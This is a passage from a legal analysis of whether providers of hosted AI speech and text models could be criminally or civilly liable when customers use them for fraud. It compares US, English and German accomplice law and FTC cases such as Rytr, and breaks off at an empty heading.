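In March 2026 the Supreme Court went further in a dispute over music piracy. Cox Communications, an internet provider, received at least 163,148 notices in two years that its subscribers were sharing copyrighted music illegally, and it cut off 32 subscribers. A jury ordered Cox to pay the music companies $1 billion, and an appeals court agreed that it was liable for contributing to the infringement.

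The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Knowing about the infringement is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, or that the service was tailored to infringement and had no commercially significant lawful use. Cox clearly met neither test, since it had discouraged piracy and its internet service has many lawful uses.

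If the same rule governed fraud, the warned provider would not be liable, because a general-purpose language model has many lawful uses and a provider that fails to act on a report has not encouraged anyone. But the rule does not formally apply to fraud. The Copyright Act does not mention secondary liability, and Thomas was limiting a doctrine that judges had developed under that one statute. Congress wrote Section 2 of the criminal code for federal crimes in general, and state courts decide what counts as aiding a civil fraud in their own states.

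The facts differ too. The notices Cox received identified internet addresses that whole households might share, so Cox could not tell who had downloaded the music, and it had no direct control over what subscribers did. A hosted model provider has an account for each customer, receives the text of each request and can refuse any of them. Its model also generates the deceptive text or speech, whereas Cox only carried other people's material.

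The Court's attitude to knowledge does carry over. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, objected that the majority had ignored older precedents and recognised too few kinds of secondary liability. She warned that internet providers no longer faced any realistic prospect of liability, whatever they knew. Yet she also thought Cox should win, because the music companies had not proved that it intended to help the pirates. So even the two justices who wanted a broader rule did not treat a very large number of ignored notices as proof of intent. That weakens the case of anyone suing a provider over unanswered abuse reports, though those reports would contain more information than Cox's notices did.

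### Wilful blindness and doing nothing

A provider risks a finding of wilful blindness if it tries to avoid liability by not finding out about the fraud. The Supreme Court set out a two-part test in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case that borrowed the rule from criminal law. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

A speech provider is wilfully blind if an analyst suspects that an account is impersonating a bank and a manager tells her not to listen to the samples because the customer pays on time. A provider that keeps no recordings because hospitals and banks insist on it is not wilfully blind, since it made that choice without any particular fraud in mind. A provider that never built a good monitoring system may be careless, but it is not wilfully blind either, because carelessness involves no belief about a particular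 customer.

Wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, but prosecutors must still prove that the provider meant the fraud to succeed. It therefore helps them less than it helps a civil plaintiff in a state that requires actual knowledge.

Lawyers distinguish misfeasance, which means doing something harmful, from nonfeasance, which means failing to prevent harm. The Supreme Court has repeatedly said that failing to act rarely makes a company an accomplice unless it had an independent duty to act. Without that limit, a phone company, landlord or bakery that served a gang would be an accomplice to its crimes. Negligence law determines whether a model provider has such a duty to strangers, and no general federal statute currently requires providers to police their customers for fraud.

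The distinction between inaction and active assistance is hard to apply to a hosted model. Keeping an account open looks like inaction by the company's staff, but the model generates a new reply to every request, and 10,000 phone calls could require well over 50,000 replies. In Taamneh the Court treated the constant operation of a platform as passive, so courts would probably look at what people at the company decided rather than what the model generated. A plaintiff's lawyer would contest that, because the model generates the replies itself, whereas a platform that displays an ISIS recruiter's video did not make the video.

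### Which suppliers prosecutors have convicted

Prosecutors have won convictions against several people who supplied tools to criminals, but mostly for offences that an AI company would not commit merely by continuing to serve a fraudulent customer.

| Supplier | Product | Offence charged or proved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Ramos, chief executive of Phantom Secure | Encrypted phones | Racketeering conspiracy | Pleaded guilty in 2018; nine years in prison |
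| Three executives of Backpage | Classified adverts | Conspiracy to facilitate prostitution and money laundering; for Michael Lacey, money laundering only | Convictions by a jury in 2023 |
| Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, developers of Samourai Wallet | Bitcoin mixer | Conspiracy to run a money-transmitting business that knowingly moved criminal proceeds | Pleaded guilty in 2025; five and four years in prison |
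| Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash | Cryptocurrency mixer | Conspiracy to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business | Conviction by a jury in August 2025, which Storm asked the judge to overturn |
| FedEx | Parcel delivery | Distributing controlled substances, and conspiracy | Prosecutors dropped the charges during the 2016 trial |

Ramos is the clearest example of a supplier who shared his customers' criminal purpose. His company, Phantom Secure, sold phones to drug traffickers, and he told undercover officers posing as traffickers that it had made them for drug trafficking.

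A mixer pools many people's cryptocurrency to hide where each payment came from. The mixer cases sound closer to AI because they concern software developers whose users committed crimes, but the developers were convicted under a law specific to moving money. Under that law, someone who runs a money-transmitting business commits a crime if he knows that the funds he transmits come from an offence, whether or not he wants the offence to succeed. No equivalent law covers selling speech or text. Storm's jury could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could try him on them again.

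Backpage and FedEx make a better comparison because both companies received warnings and kept serving the customers. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a practitioner's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, compares the two. Backpage's staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from adverts, published the edited adverts, and coached advertisers on how to get through moderation. They limited how many reports they sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. When Craigslist, a competitor, closed its adult section, Backpage pursued the business. Backpage's chief executive and sales director pleaded guilty and testified against the other defendants.

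FedEx shipped drugs for online pharmacies that issued prescriptions based on a questionnaire. Prosecutors alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had told FedEx this was illegal, and that it kept shipping for some pharmacies after learning that their owners had been arrested. UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, but FedEx went to trial. Prosecutors dropped the case after four days without explaining why. The judge had expressed doubts that FedEx intended illegal distribution. He had also asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who dealt with the company regularly and never told it to stop shipping for any pharmacy.

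Just Security attributes the different results to how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company shaped its business around them. That seems right, although a dropped prosecution sets no precedent and is weak evidence of how a jury would have decided.

Federal prosecutors have also signalled restraint. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said in a speech about digital assets that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He added that a developer who contributes to an open-source project without meaning to assist a crime is not criminally liable. This position helps developers of open-weight models. They supply nothing further to the fraudster once they have published a model, so prosecutors would have to find criminal intent in the decision to publish. The speech does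 not bind state prosecutors, however, and a future administration could change the policy.

### The three versions of the example case

The unaware provider is not an accomplice under either criminal or civil law. It knows that some customers commit fraud, just as Twitter knew that ISIS used its platform and the gun makers knew that some dealers sold guns illegally. The victims could argue that 10,000 calls in a bank's name should have alerted it, but that would show only carelessness. Wilful blindness would require someone at the company to have suspected this account and chosen not to look.

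The participating provider is an accomplice. Tuning a voice to sound more like the bank's staff, at the request of someone the provider knows is a fraudster, is an affirmative act whose only purpose is to make the fraud work. Advertising where affiliates gather is a modern form of the pharmacy's high-pressure selling. Prosecutors could charge wire fraud through Section 2, and perhaps conspiracy. They would not need to show that the directors approved. A company is criminally liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, so one engineer who did the tuning to keep the account would be enough. In a civil suit, each of the month's 30 victims would have a strong claim for the $4,000 they lost.

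A provider that has been warned is a harder case. A prosecutor or a victim's lawyer would first distinguish the Mexican suit, in which nobody could say which dealers were breaking the law and the manufacturers did not sell to them. Here, the report identifies the account, the provider bills it directly, and the crimes are specific. Taamneh also differs, because ISIS had not used Twitter to carry out the nightclub shooting, whereas the fraud platform uses the provider's voice to commit each fraud. The demanding "pervasive, systemic, and culpable" standard is for plaintiffs who cannot show that connection. After the report, the provider is also no longer indifferent in the way a company with a billion anonymous users is, because it has been told that a customer is robbing people with its product and it keeps supplying the product. Under Rosemond, someone who actively takes part in a crime with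 full knowledge intends it.

The provider's lawyer would reply that Rosemond's footnote exempts this situation from that rule, or at least leaves it open, because the provider gave the operator the same service at the same price as every other customer. The pharmacy in Direct Sales did much more than keep filling orders, as Kagan stressed when she explained why the case did not help Mexico. FedEx had warnings, and prosecutors could not finish their case against it. Cox had more than 163,000 notices. The provider also had little to gain from the fraud, since the operator pays $3,000 a month whether or not the calls succeed. Besides, even a credible report does not establish fraud, and competitors and cranks send reports too.

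The provider has the better argument on the criminal charge. Some proof of purpose is missing, and after Smith & Wesson a federal court is unlikely to infer purpose from continued service alone. Just Security similarly concludes that even warnings are unlikely to create liability without purposeful action to assist the crime.

The civil claim is a closer call. In a state that follows the reasoning of Casey, a provider that read the report, believed it and kept the account open has actual knowledge of a specific wrong, and its help is very substantial. A judge there should probably let the case go to trial. In a state whose courts borrow the Supreme Court's language about culpable participation, the judge might well dismiss it.

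Much would depend on what the provider did with the report. An unread message in an abuse inbox is weak evidence of knowledge, but an internal note that reads "this is clearly fraud" is strong evidence. The provider's response time also matters, though it should be allowed a short time to check that it isn't about to cut off a real bank's call centre. In the example case, the fraud claims about one victim a day, so a three-day investigation would cost victims around $12,000. A month without a response would cost them around $120,000 and would be hard to justify as time spent investigating.

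Small acts could also make a provider a participant in the fraud after it has been warned. If its staff raised the account's limit on simultaneous calls after reading the report, or restored the account after a suspension without asking questions, a prosecutor would have evidence of the kind of special treatment that was missing in Taamneh. Advising the operator on how to reword a script that a filter had blocked would be worse, because Backpage did almost exactly that. An automatic volume discount should matter less than the pharmacy's discounts did, if every large customer gets it.

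### Florida's investigation and the push for new laws

No American prosecutor seems to have charged a model provider over a customer's fraud. The closest thing to a test is Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced the investigation on 21 April 2026, after prosecutors had reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

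Florida treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal, meaning someone who committed it. Because ChatGPT is not a person, a prosecutor would ordinarily have to show that somebody who works for OpenAI had the required mental state. This is probably why the subpoena demanded organisation charts and lists of employees as well as the company's policies on threats and on reporting crimes to the police. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reported that by September the office was examining what OpenAI's executives knew and how they were involved.

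OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged illegal activity (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She also said the company had volunteered information to the police.

The widow of one of the dead men has sued OpenAI in federal court, in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*. Her complaint alleges that the gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that the police might be needed (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's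 Crimes*). The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The judge does not seem to have ruled yet.

The criminal investigation was still open in September, and news coverage up to then mentions no charges. Florida has also brought a civil suit against OpenAI, which a federal judge sent back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). On 29 September, Rohrer reported in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) that Uthmeier had asked for an injunction in that suit.

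Even a conviction in Florida would have little bearing on fraud platforms. The case concerns a chatbot's advice to a user, who then allegedly acted on his own. In a fraud platform, the customer builds the model into a product, and the model's output is what deceives the victim. This makes the link to the harm much closer, but it doesn't help prove what anyone at the provider intended.

Homicide prosecutors can also rely on recklessness for some offences. Just Security gives the example of Marjorie Knoller, a Californian dog owner whom a jury convicted of second-degree murder after she ignored repeated warnings about the dogs that killed her neighbour. However, when Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide over a fire in one of its Pinto cars, the jury acquitted the company. This kind of recklessness is not enough for wire fraud, which requires an intent to defraud. A provider that ignores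 the risk of scams could therefore be liable only as an accomplice, if at all.

Besides testing current law, Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties on 8 September 2026 for companies whose AI products take part in crimes. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, companies that own, control or distribute such a product would be liable, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. They could face fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of their business in the state.

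His office has not released the full text, as The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) noted, so it is unclear whether prosecutors would have to prove that the company intended to help. If they had to prove only that the AI participated in the crime, the proposal would cover the unaware provider in the example case, whose model speaks to all 30 victims, and the cloud companies that distribute other firms' models. If they still had to prove intent, it would add new penalties but cover few providers that present law misses. Florida's legislature will not consider the idea before its regular session in March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

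On 30 September, a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced AI models when the models are misused. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent harm, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their main concern was cyberattacks by out-of-control AI agents, and no bill seems to have followed so far. Congress could set a lower standard than intent. The Federal Trade Commission already relies on one in civil cases against companies that supply others with the means to deceive.

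## Assistance and fraud-tool offences in English and German law

The warned provider probably escapes criminal liability in the United States because prosecutors could not prove that it wanted the fraud to succeed. English and German prosecutors would not have to prove that. In England it can be enough that the provider believed the fraud would happen, and in Germany that it knew of the fraud or thought it extremely likely. Courts in both countries could therefore, in principle, convict in some cases where an American court would acquit, but neither country seems to have prosecuted a model provider over a customer's fraud.

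### Helping a crime in England

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that under ordinary English law, an accomplice must intentionally help or encourage the offender. Slight encouragement can be enough. Krook cites R v Giannetto (1997), in which the Court of Appeal accepted that it would be enough for a husband to say "oh goody" on hearing of a plan to kill his wife.

English courts have also long been tougher than American ones on suppliers who do not care what their customers do. In National Coal Board v Gamble (1959), a weighbridge operator told a lorry driver that his load was over the legal limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court upheld the Coal Board's conviction for aiding the offence. Mr Justice Devlin wrote that a man who sells a gun for a murder can be an accomplice even if he cares only about the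 profit. The U.S. Supreme Court left almost the same question open in its Rosemond footnote.

In Part 2 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, Parliament made it an offence to do something capable of helping a crime, even if no one goes on to commit it. Before the Act, a person who assisted a crime committed no offence if the crime never took place. Under section 44, the helper must intend to help, and according to the Act's explanatory notes, foreseeing that an act will help is not the same as intending it to.

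Section 45 matters more for a model provider. It covers a person who believes that the crime will happen and that his act will help, even if he would rather it didn't happen. The maximum sentence is the same as for the crime itself, so ten years in prison for fraud.

Believing that a customer *might* be a fraudster does not meet the test in section 45, although section 47 relaxes that test. The provider must believe that the conduct, here phone calls in a bank's name, will take place, but it need only be reckless about whether the caller is dishonest and whether what he says is untrue. A provider that can see the scripts knows that the calls will continue. If a report then alerts it to a serious risk that the customer has nothing to do with the bank, a prosecutor could argue that this is enough for section 45.

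The High Court has read section 45 broadly. In *Omar Scott v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2022), Scott had exchanged calls and texts with a prisoner's illegal mobile phone, and a district judge convicted him of encouraging the prisoner to keep it. Scott argued that the prisoner's crime was complete before they spoke. The High Court held that section 45 also covers help with a crime that is still going on, which would be true of a fraud platform's calls. The district judge had thought it irrelevant whether the prisoner would have kept the phone anyway. On that view, a provider could not defend itself by arguing that the operator would have bought a voice elsewhere.

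Section 46 applies when someone believes that one or more of several crimes will happen but does not know which. Read literally, it might even cover the unaware provider, since every large provider, like every phone company, believes that some of its customers will commit fraud and that its service will help them. Section 50 protects both by giving a defence to people who acted reasonably in the circumstances as they knew them or reasonably believed them to be. The defendant has to prove this defence, and the court considers the seriousness of the expected crime and the defendant's claimed purpose. The defence should easily cover a provider that offers a general-purpose model with decent safeguards, but it would be weaker for one with none, so the quality of safeguards could matter in England even when nobody has reported a particular account.

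Lawyers have complained about these offences for years. In 2013 the House of Commons Justice Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* called them "tortuous", a word it took from the Court of Appeal. Offences this broad and unclear leave a lot to prosecutors' discretion, and a prosecutor seems very unlikely to charge a phone company under section 46.

An American provider can commit these offences from abroad if it knows or believes that the crime might take place even partly in England or Wales. A Californian company that voices scripts in the name of a British bank would find it difficult to deny that belief. A company in an EU country has more protection, because English prosecutors can charge an online service based there only if public policy requires it and the prosecution is proportionate.

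### Supplying tools for fraud

Section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer any "article" while knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud, or intending it to be used for fraud. Section 8 extends "article" to programs and electronic data. The explanatory note to section 7 gives the example of a person who makes devices that cause electricity meters to under-record. The maximum sentence is again ten years.

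This offence fits the platform operator almost exactly, because he designed the software for fraud and rents it to affiliates. Prosecutors would not have to find a victim who lost money. An affiliate who merely has the software under his control commits a lesser offence under section 6, with a maximum sentence of five years.

A general-purpose speech model does not fit the fraud-tool offence, because nobody designed it for fraud and its provider does not intend that use. A prosecutor might instead treat each audio clip as an article in its own right. A clip that impersonates a bank warning a customer about her account is electronic data, and its only use is in fraud. A provider that knew this would arguably be supplying a tool for fraud every time it returned such a clip. The argument is untested, and section 45 fits the same conduct more naturally.

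The participating provider has no such argument, because it adapts a voice for a customer it knows to be a fraudster. Directors and managers who consented to or connived at the work would be guilty along with the company.

### Failing to prevent fraud

Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation in the UK can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud, and prosecutors do not have to show that its managers knew about the fraud, according to the Home Office's *Offence of 'failure to prevent fraud' introduced by ECCTA*. The offence concerns fraud by the organisation's own people, so it is a poor fit for a model provider whose weak safeguards let outsiders commit fraud.

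Under section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, the fraud must be committed by a person "associated" with the company who intends it to benefit the company or someone to whom he provides services on its behalf. Employees, agents and subsidiaries count as associates, as does anyone else who performs services for the company or on its behalf. The operator of a fraud platform is only a customer of the AI provider. He performs no services for the provider, and he steals for his own benefit.

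Under the Act, companies have a defence if they had reasonable procedures to stop their associates from committing fraud. Training sales staff would count, but checking customers' identity at sign-up is largely irrelevant to this defence. The offence therefore gives providers little reason to improve the safeguards that would stop a fraud platform.

A customer's fraud can still come within the offence if an employee helps with it, because the Act counts aiding and abetting as a fraud offence. The Home Office's 2024 guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, gives the example of an employee who drafts a false letter to a bank and gets a client to sign it so that the employee's company can obtain a loan. The company could be liable even though the client made the false statement. Similarly, an AI company's salesman might raise a fraudster's call limit to earn commission,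 knowing what the calls are for. The Home Office treats commission as evidence of intent to benefit the company, since the salesman earns it only if the company makes the sale.

The offence applies only to organisations that exceed at least two of three thresholds: turnover of £36 million, assets of £18 million and 250 employees. A reseller that acts as the provider's agent is an associate, but one that buys access in bulk and sells it under its own name probably is not.

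### Everyday business in German law

Section 27 of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who intentionally helps another person commit an intentional crime. Almost anything that furthers the crime counts as help, even at the planning stage, and the crime need not depend on it. The helper must know the essentials of the crime and know that he is furthering it. He need not want it to succeed, and he can be guilty even if he tells the offender that he disapproves.

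Applied without limits, that rule would make criminals of many shopkeepers. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) therefore has a special test for "neutral" acts, meaning things people do in the ordinary course of their jobs. It first set out the test in a case about assisting fraud:

- If the customer's only aim is to commit a crime and the supplier knows it, the supplier is guilty, because his act has lost its everyday character.
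- If the supplier merely thinks a crime possible, he is usually not guilty.
- However, he is guilty if he recognised a risk so high that he was in effect taking up the cause of an obvious criminal.

In the leading case, the BGH (2000) upheld the conviction of a savings-bank employee who had helped five customers hide money from the tax authorities. He recorded each transfer to Luxembourg and Switzerland as two cash transactions and wrote a code on the paying-in slip instead of the customer's name, although he could have used an ordinary transfer. He had tried to talk the customers out of it and gained nothing personally. In some cases he did not know for certain what they intended, but tax evasion was the obvious explanation. The court gave no weight to the argument that the customers could have gone to another bank.

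The test can protect ordinary trade even with someone known to be committing a crime. A building contractor had kept hiring a subcontractor who he knew was evading social-security contributions. The trial court treated the contracts themselves as criminal assistance, along with renting him workers' housing and introducing him to a tax adviser. The BGH (2025) disagreed, because the subcontractor was doing real building work and all of these things were useful to him apart from the crime. The contractor was still guilty, because he had helped the subcontractor move work from one short-lived company to the next and had kept misleading records.

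Unlike the contractor, the operator of a fraud platform has no lawful business alongside the fraud. He buys synthetic speech to deceive people, so the protection that covered the contractor's ordinary dealings would not help a model provider that knew this. It also would not matter that the provider sold him the same service at the same price as everyone else, although that is the provider's best argument in an American court.

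### A German study of illegal images

The closest published analysis of a model provider's position under section 27 concerns images of child sexual abuse. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues had two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars separately assess the same invented scenario and then resolve their disagreements. In the scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and makes illegal images with it. The developer built in up-to-date safeguards but has no control over the model after release. The user is the main offender, and the person responsible for the model might be liable for assisting. The team then varied eleven properties of the model and how the developer offers it. The table gives the ones most relevant here, with a judgement on whether each result carries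 over to fraud.

| Property | Result for illegal images | Does it carry over to fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| Another company modifies the model | Liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last | Yes |
| The stated purpose includes nudity | Helps to prove intent | Yes, for a service promoted as good at imitating banks |
| The provider hosts the model | It may learn of misuse and can act; its safeguards must be current at every request, not just at download | Yes |
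| The terms of use forbid the crime | No protection, and possibly evidence that the provider foresaw the risk | Yes, but foresight proves little for an everyday service |
| Safeguards are outdated or missing | May show that the provider accepted the risk | Only in part |
| The provider stores, shares or sells what users make | Can become a separate offence once it knows | Mostly not, because a stored scam script is not contraband |
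| The server and the people are abroad | German prosecutors can act anyway | Only if the fraud has a link to Germany, such as a victim there |

The conclusion about weak safeguards is the least certain. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that a provider without state-of-the-art moderation may have consciously accepted that users would commit crimes, which could amount to intent. They do not apply the BGH's test for everyday business acts, under which accepting the mere possibility of a crime is usually not enough. A court would probably apply that test to a speech model with thousands of lawful customers, so weak safeguards alone should not make a provider criminally liable if it is unaware of the fraud.

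Good safeguards are also harder to define for fraud than for abusive images, because an abusive image is illegal whoever makes it, but a scam script may match a real bank's wording.

The paper reports no known criminal case against a generative AI provider and acknowledges that other experts might read the law differently. But it notes that German prosecutors have pursued a new kind of intermediary before. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because users could reach child-abuse images through the company's internet service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

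### The warned provider in each system

If the bank in the example case and its customers are British or German, the outcome depends largely on how people at the provider understood the report.

If nobody read it, the provider is in much the same position as an unaware provider and is very unlikely to be convicted in either country.

If an employee read the report, thought it might be true and did nothing, English law is probably the strictest of the three. The provider could see that the calls in the bank's name would continue, and it was arguably reckless about whether they were honest. It would have to show that leaving the account open was reasonable. Taking three days to check the report should count as reasonable, as should keeping the account running at the request of police who were tracing the operator, but keeping it open for the $3,000 a month in fees would not. In Germany the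 same employee would probably not be liable unless the report was so convincing that fraud was by far the most likely explanation. A report based on the platform's own code might well be that convincing.

A manager who read the report, believed it and kept the account open would probably be guilty under both English and German law. This is their biggest difference from US law, which would also require proof of intent.

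The three countries also differ in whom prosecutors can charge. A US company can be guilty because of what a junior employee did at work. In England, prosecutors generally need a senior manager whose conduct and state of mind they can attribute to the company, so a report that never gets past the abuse team may not be enough. German criminal law does not apply to companies, so the prosecutor has to find an individual who knew of the fraud and identify a specific act of help. In the building case, the BGH overturned one count because the trial court had found only that the contractor entered into and maintained a business relationship. A charge that a manager "continued to serve the customer" could fail for the same reason. A charge based on a recorded decision to reject the report and leave the account running would be much stronger. If a manager is guilty, the German authorities can fine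 the company separately.

A finding of assistance would also help German victims recover their money, because the Civil Code makes an assistant jointly liable with the main offender. The 30 victims could claim the whole $120,000 from the provider's side without finding the operator. British victims may need such a claim less, because UK banks must reimburse many people tricked into making a payment.

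## Consumer-protection and telephone rules on helping deceivers

The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive under the FTC Act, and its telemarketing rule requires only that a company knew about its customer's violations or deliberately avoided finding out. As written, these provisions threaten a provider that has been warned about a customer's fraud more than any other part of American law does. However, the FTC's current leaders interpret its powers narrowly, and fraud victims cannot sue under the Act themselves.

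### Unfairness, and supplying the means to deceive

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Deception requires a misleading statement or omission that matters to consumers' decisions. A company that provides AI speech models makes no claims of its own to the person who answers a scam call, so the FTC would have to rely on unfairness or on a special theory of supplier liability.

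To count as unfair, a practice must do consumers serious harm, or be likely to, and they must have no reasonable way of avoiding it. The harm must also be greater than any good the practice does for consumers or competition.

A company can meet this test even though its customers commit the fraud. In FTC v. Neovi (2010), a federal appeals court held the company behind Qchex liable. The website let customers create and send cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account. Qchex froze more than 13,000 accounts for fraud, but only after their holders had drawn cheques worth over $400 million. The court reasoned that the company had created and delivered the cheques itself while having reason to believe that many were fraudulent. It said the FTC did not need to prove that the company actually knew of the harm.

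Like Qchex, a speech provider makes the thing that deceives the victim, so Neovi is the most dangerous precedent for a provider with weak safeguards. But Qchex had seen an extraordinary amount of fraud on its own service. A voice saying that it is calling from a bank also often has an honest use, while a cheque drawn on a stranger's account has none.

Under the means and instrumentalities theory, a supplier that gives others the tools to deceive the public itself violates Section 5 of the FTC Act. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), written by the FTC's current chairman, traces the theory's history. It began with a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops it sold to knew the labels were false. In 1922 the Supreme Court held it responsible anyway, since it had given the shops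 what they needed to defraud their customers. The FTC later used the theory against makers of punch boards for illegal lotteries and, more recently, against people who ran pyramid schemes and supplied recruits with false sales pitches.

Ferguson argued that when a product has both honest and dishonest uses, the supplier is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. He relied on Waltham Watch v. FTC (1963), in which a clockmaker had licensed its famous name to another company. That company led buyers to think that the clockmaker had made the licensee's clocks. The licence itself was ordinary, but an appeals court held the clockmaker liable because it carried on with the arrangement after learning of the deception.

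A provider whose only fault was knowingly serving a fraudster would argue that the FTC's means-and-instrumentalities theory imposes liability for aiding and abetting, which Congress never authorized the FTC to do. The FTC has usually described means and instrumentalities as direct liability for the supplier's own wrong, but Ferguson noted that some courts have treated it as a kind of aiding and abetting. The FTC Act does not mention aiding and abetting, and in Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank (1994), a securities case, the Supreme Court refused to allow civil suits for aiding and abetting where Congress had not provided for them.

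### The Rytr case

In September 2024, the FTC for the first time charged the maker of a generative AI tool, Rytr, with supplying the means to deceive. Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 functions, one of which drafted customer reviews. A user typed in a few keywords and chose a tone, and the tool returned up to three versions. The FTC alleged that the drafts contained specific details the user had never supplied, so they would almost certainly be false if the user posted them. It also charged Rytr with an unfair practice, alleging that the review function had little or no legitimate use and was likely to flood the market with fake reviews.

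The FTC's best evidence was the number of draft reviews that subscribers had generated. According to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000, and another 114 had each generated more than 1,000. But the agency did not identify any review that anyone had posted.

According to the FTC, its commissioners voted 3–2 in December 2024 to finalize a settlement that barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

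Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republican commissioners, had dissented. Ferguson objected that the majority's reasoning would make it illegal to sell pencils, printers or word processors, since someone could use any of them to write a false review. Holyoak focused on unfairness, arguing that the FTC had speculated about harm instead of proving it and had given no weight to the benefits of a tool that helps people write honest reviews. She pointed out that even an inaccurate draft can remind a customer of something worth mentioning.

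The dissenters' party won control of the agency a month later. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On those grounds the two remaining commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, voted in December 2025 to cancel the settlement. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025), the agency had reopened an order on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify it rather than cancel it.

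In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners accepted that means and instrumentalities can apply in at least three situations, and found that the case against Rytr fitted none of them:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material. Rytr had not written any such material itself, the commissioners reasoned. Its customers might have used the tool to do so.
- The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's was not, because an honest customer could use it for a first draft.
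- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law. The large numbers of drafts did not show that Rytr knew about any deception, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

The unfairness charge failed because the FTC had not shown any injury, or a likelihood of one, and had not properly weighed the benefits.

This gives model providers some comfort, but less than the headlines suggested. The commissioners kept "has reason to know", which is a lower standard than knowledge and far below intent. Ferguson had written in his dissent that the government must show the defendant "knew", so it is not entirely clear how much weight he would give the lower standard. The comparison with pencils also fits a hosted model poorly, because the provider receives every sentence.

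The commissioners' treatment of authorship helps providers more. They regarded the text as the customer's work even though Rytr's model had generated the false details. On that view, OpenAI would not be the author of the false statements GPT-4o-mini generates in the role of a bank employee, and the FTC could not treat them as deceptive material that OpenAI supplied. No court has ruled on the point, because Rytr agreed first to the settlement and then to its cancellation. A future Commission could take a different view.

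### What survives: the Active Listening cases

The FTC revived the theory in May 2026. Cox Media Group, a large American marketing and media company, had sold small businesses an advertising service called Active Listening, which supposedly identified likely buyers from conversations that their phones and other devices overheard. The service used no such conversations. It consisted of email lists that two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, had bought from data brokers and supplied at a markup.

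The FTC charged all three companies with deceiving customers and added a means-and-instrumentalities charge against the two suppliers. MindSift provided sales language for Cox, including the question "Where do you want us to listen?", and ghost-wrote replies to sceptical customers, according to the FTC's *Complaint* against MindSift. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the suppliers $25,000 each, the FTC announced. The agency made the settlements final on 26 August, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026).

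DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) describes this as a traditional use of the theory, and apparently the first since the Rytr reversal. MindSift wrote the false statements about its own product and must have known that it was not listening to anybody, whereas a speech provider whose customer impersonates a bank does not write the false statements and may not know about them. The cases therefore show that the theory is still in use but do little to extend it to model providers.

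A comparable AI company would be one that wrote a fraud platform's advertising, or lied to its own customers about its safeguards.

### The impersonation rule

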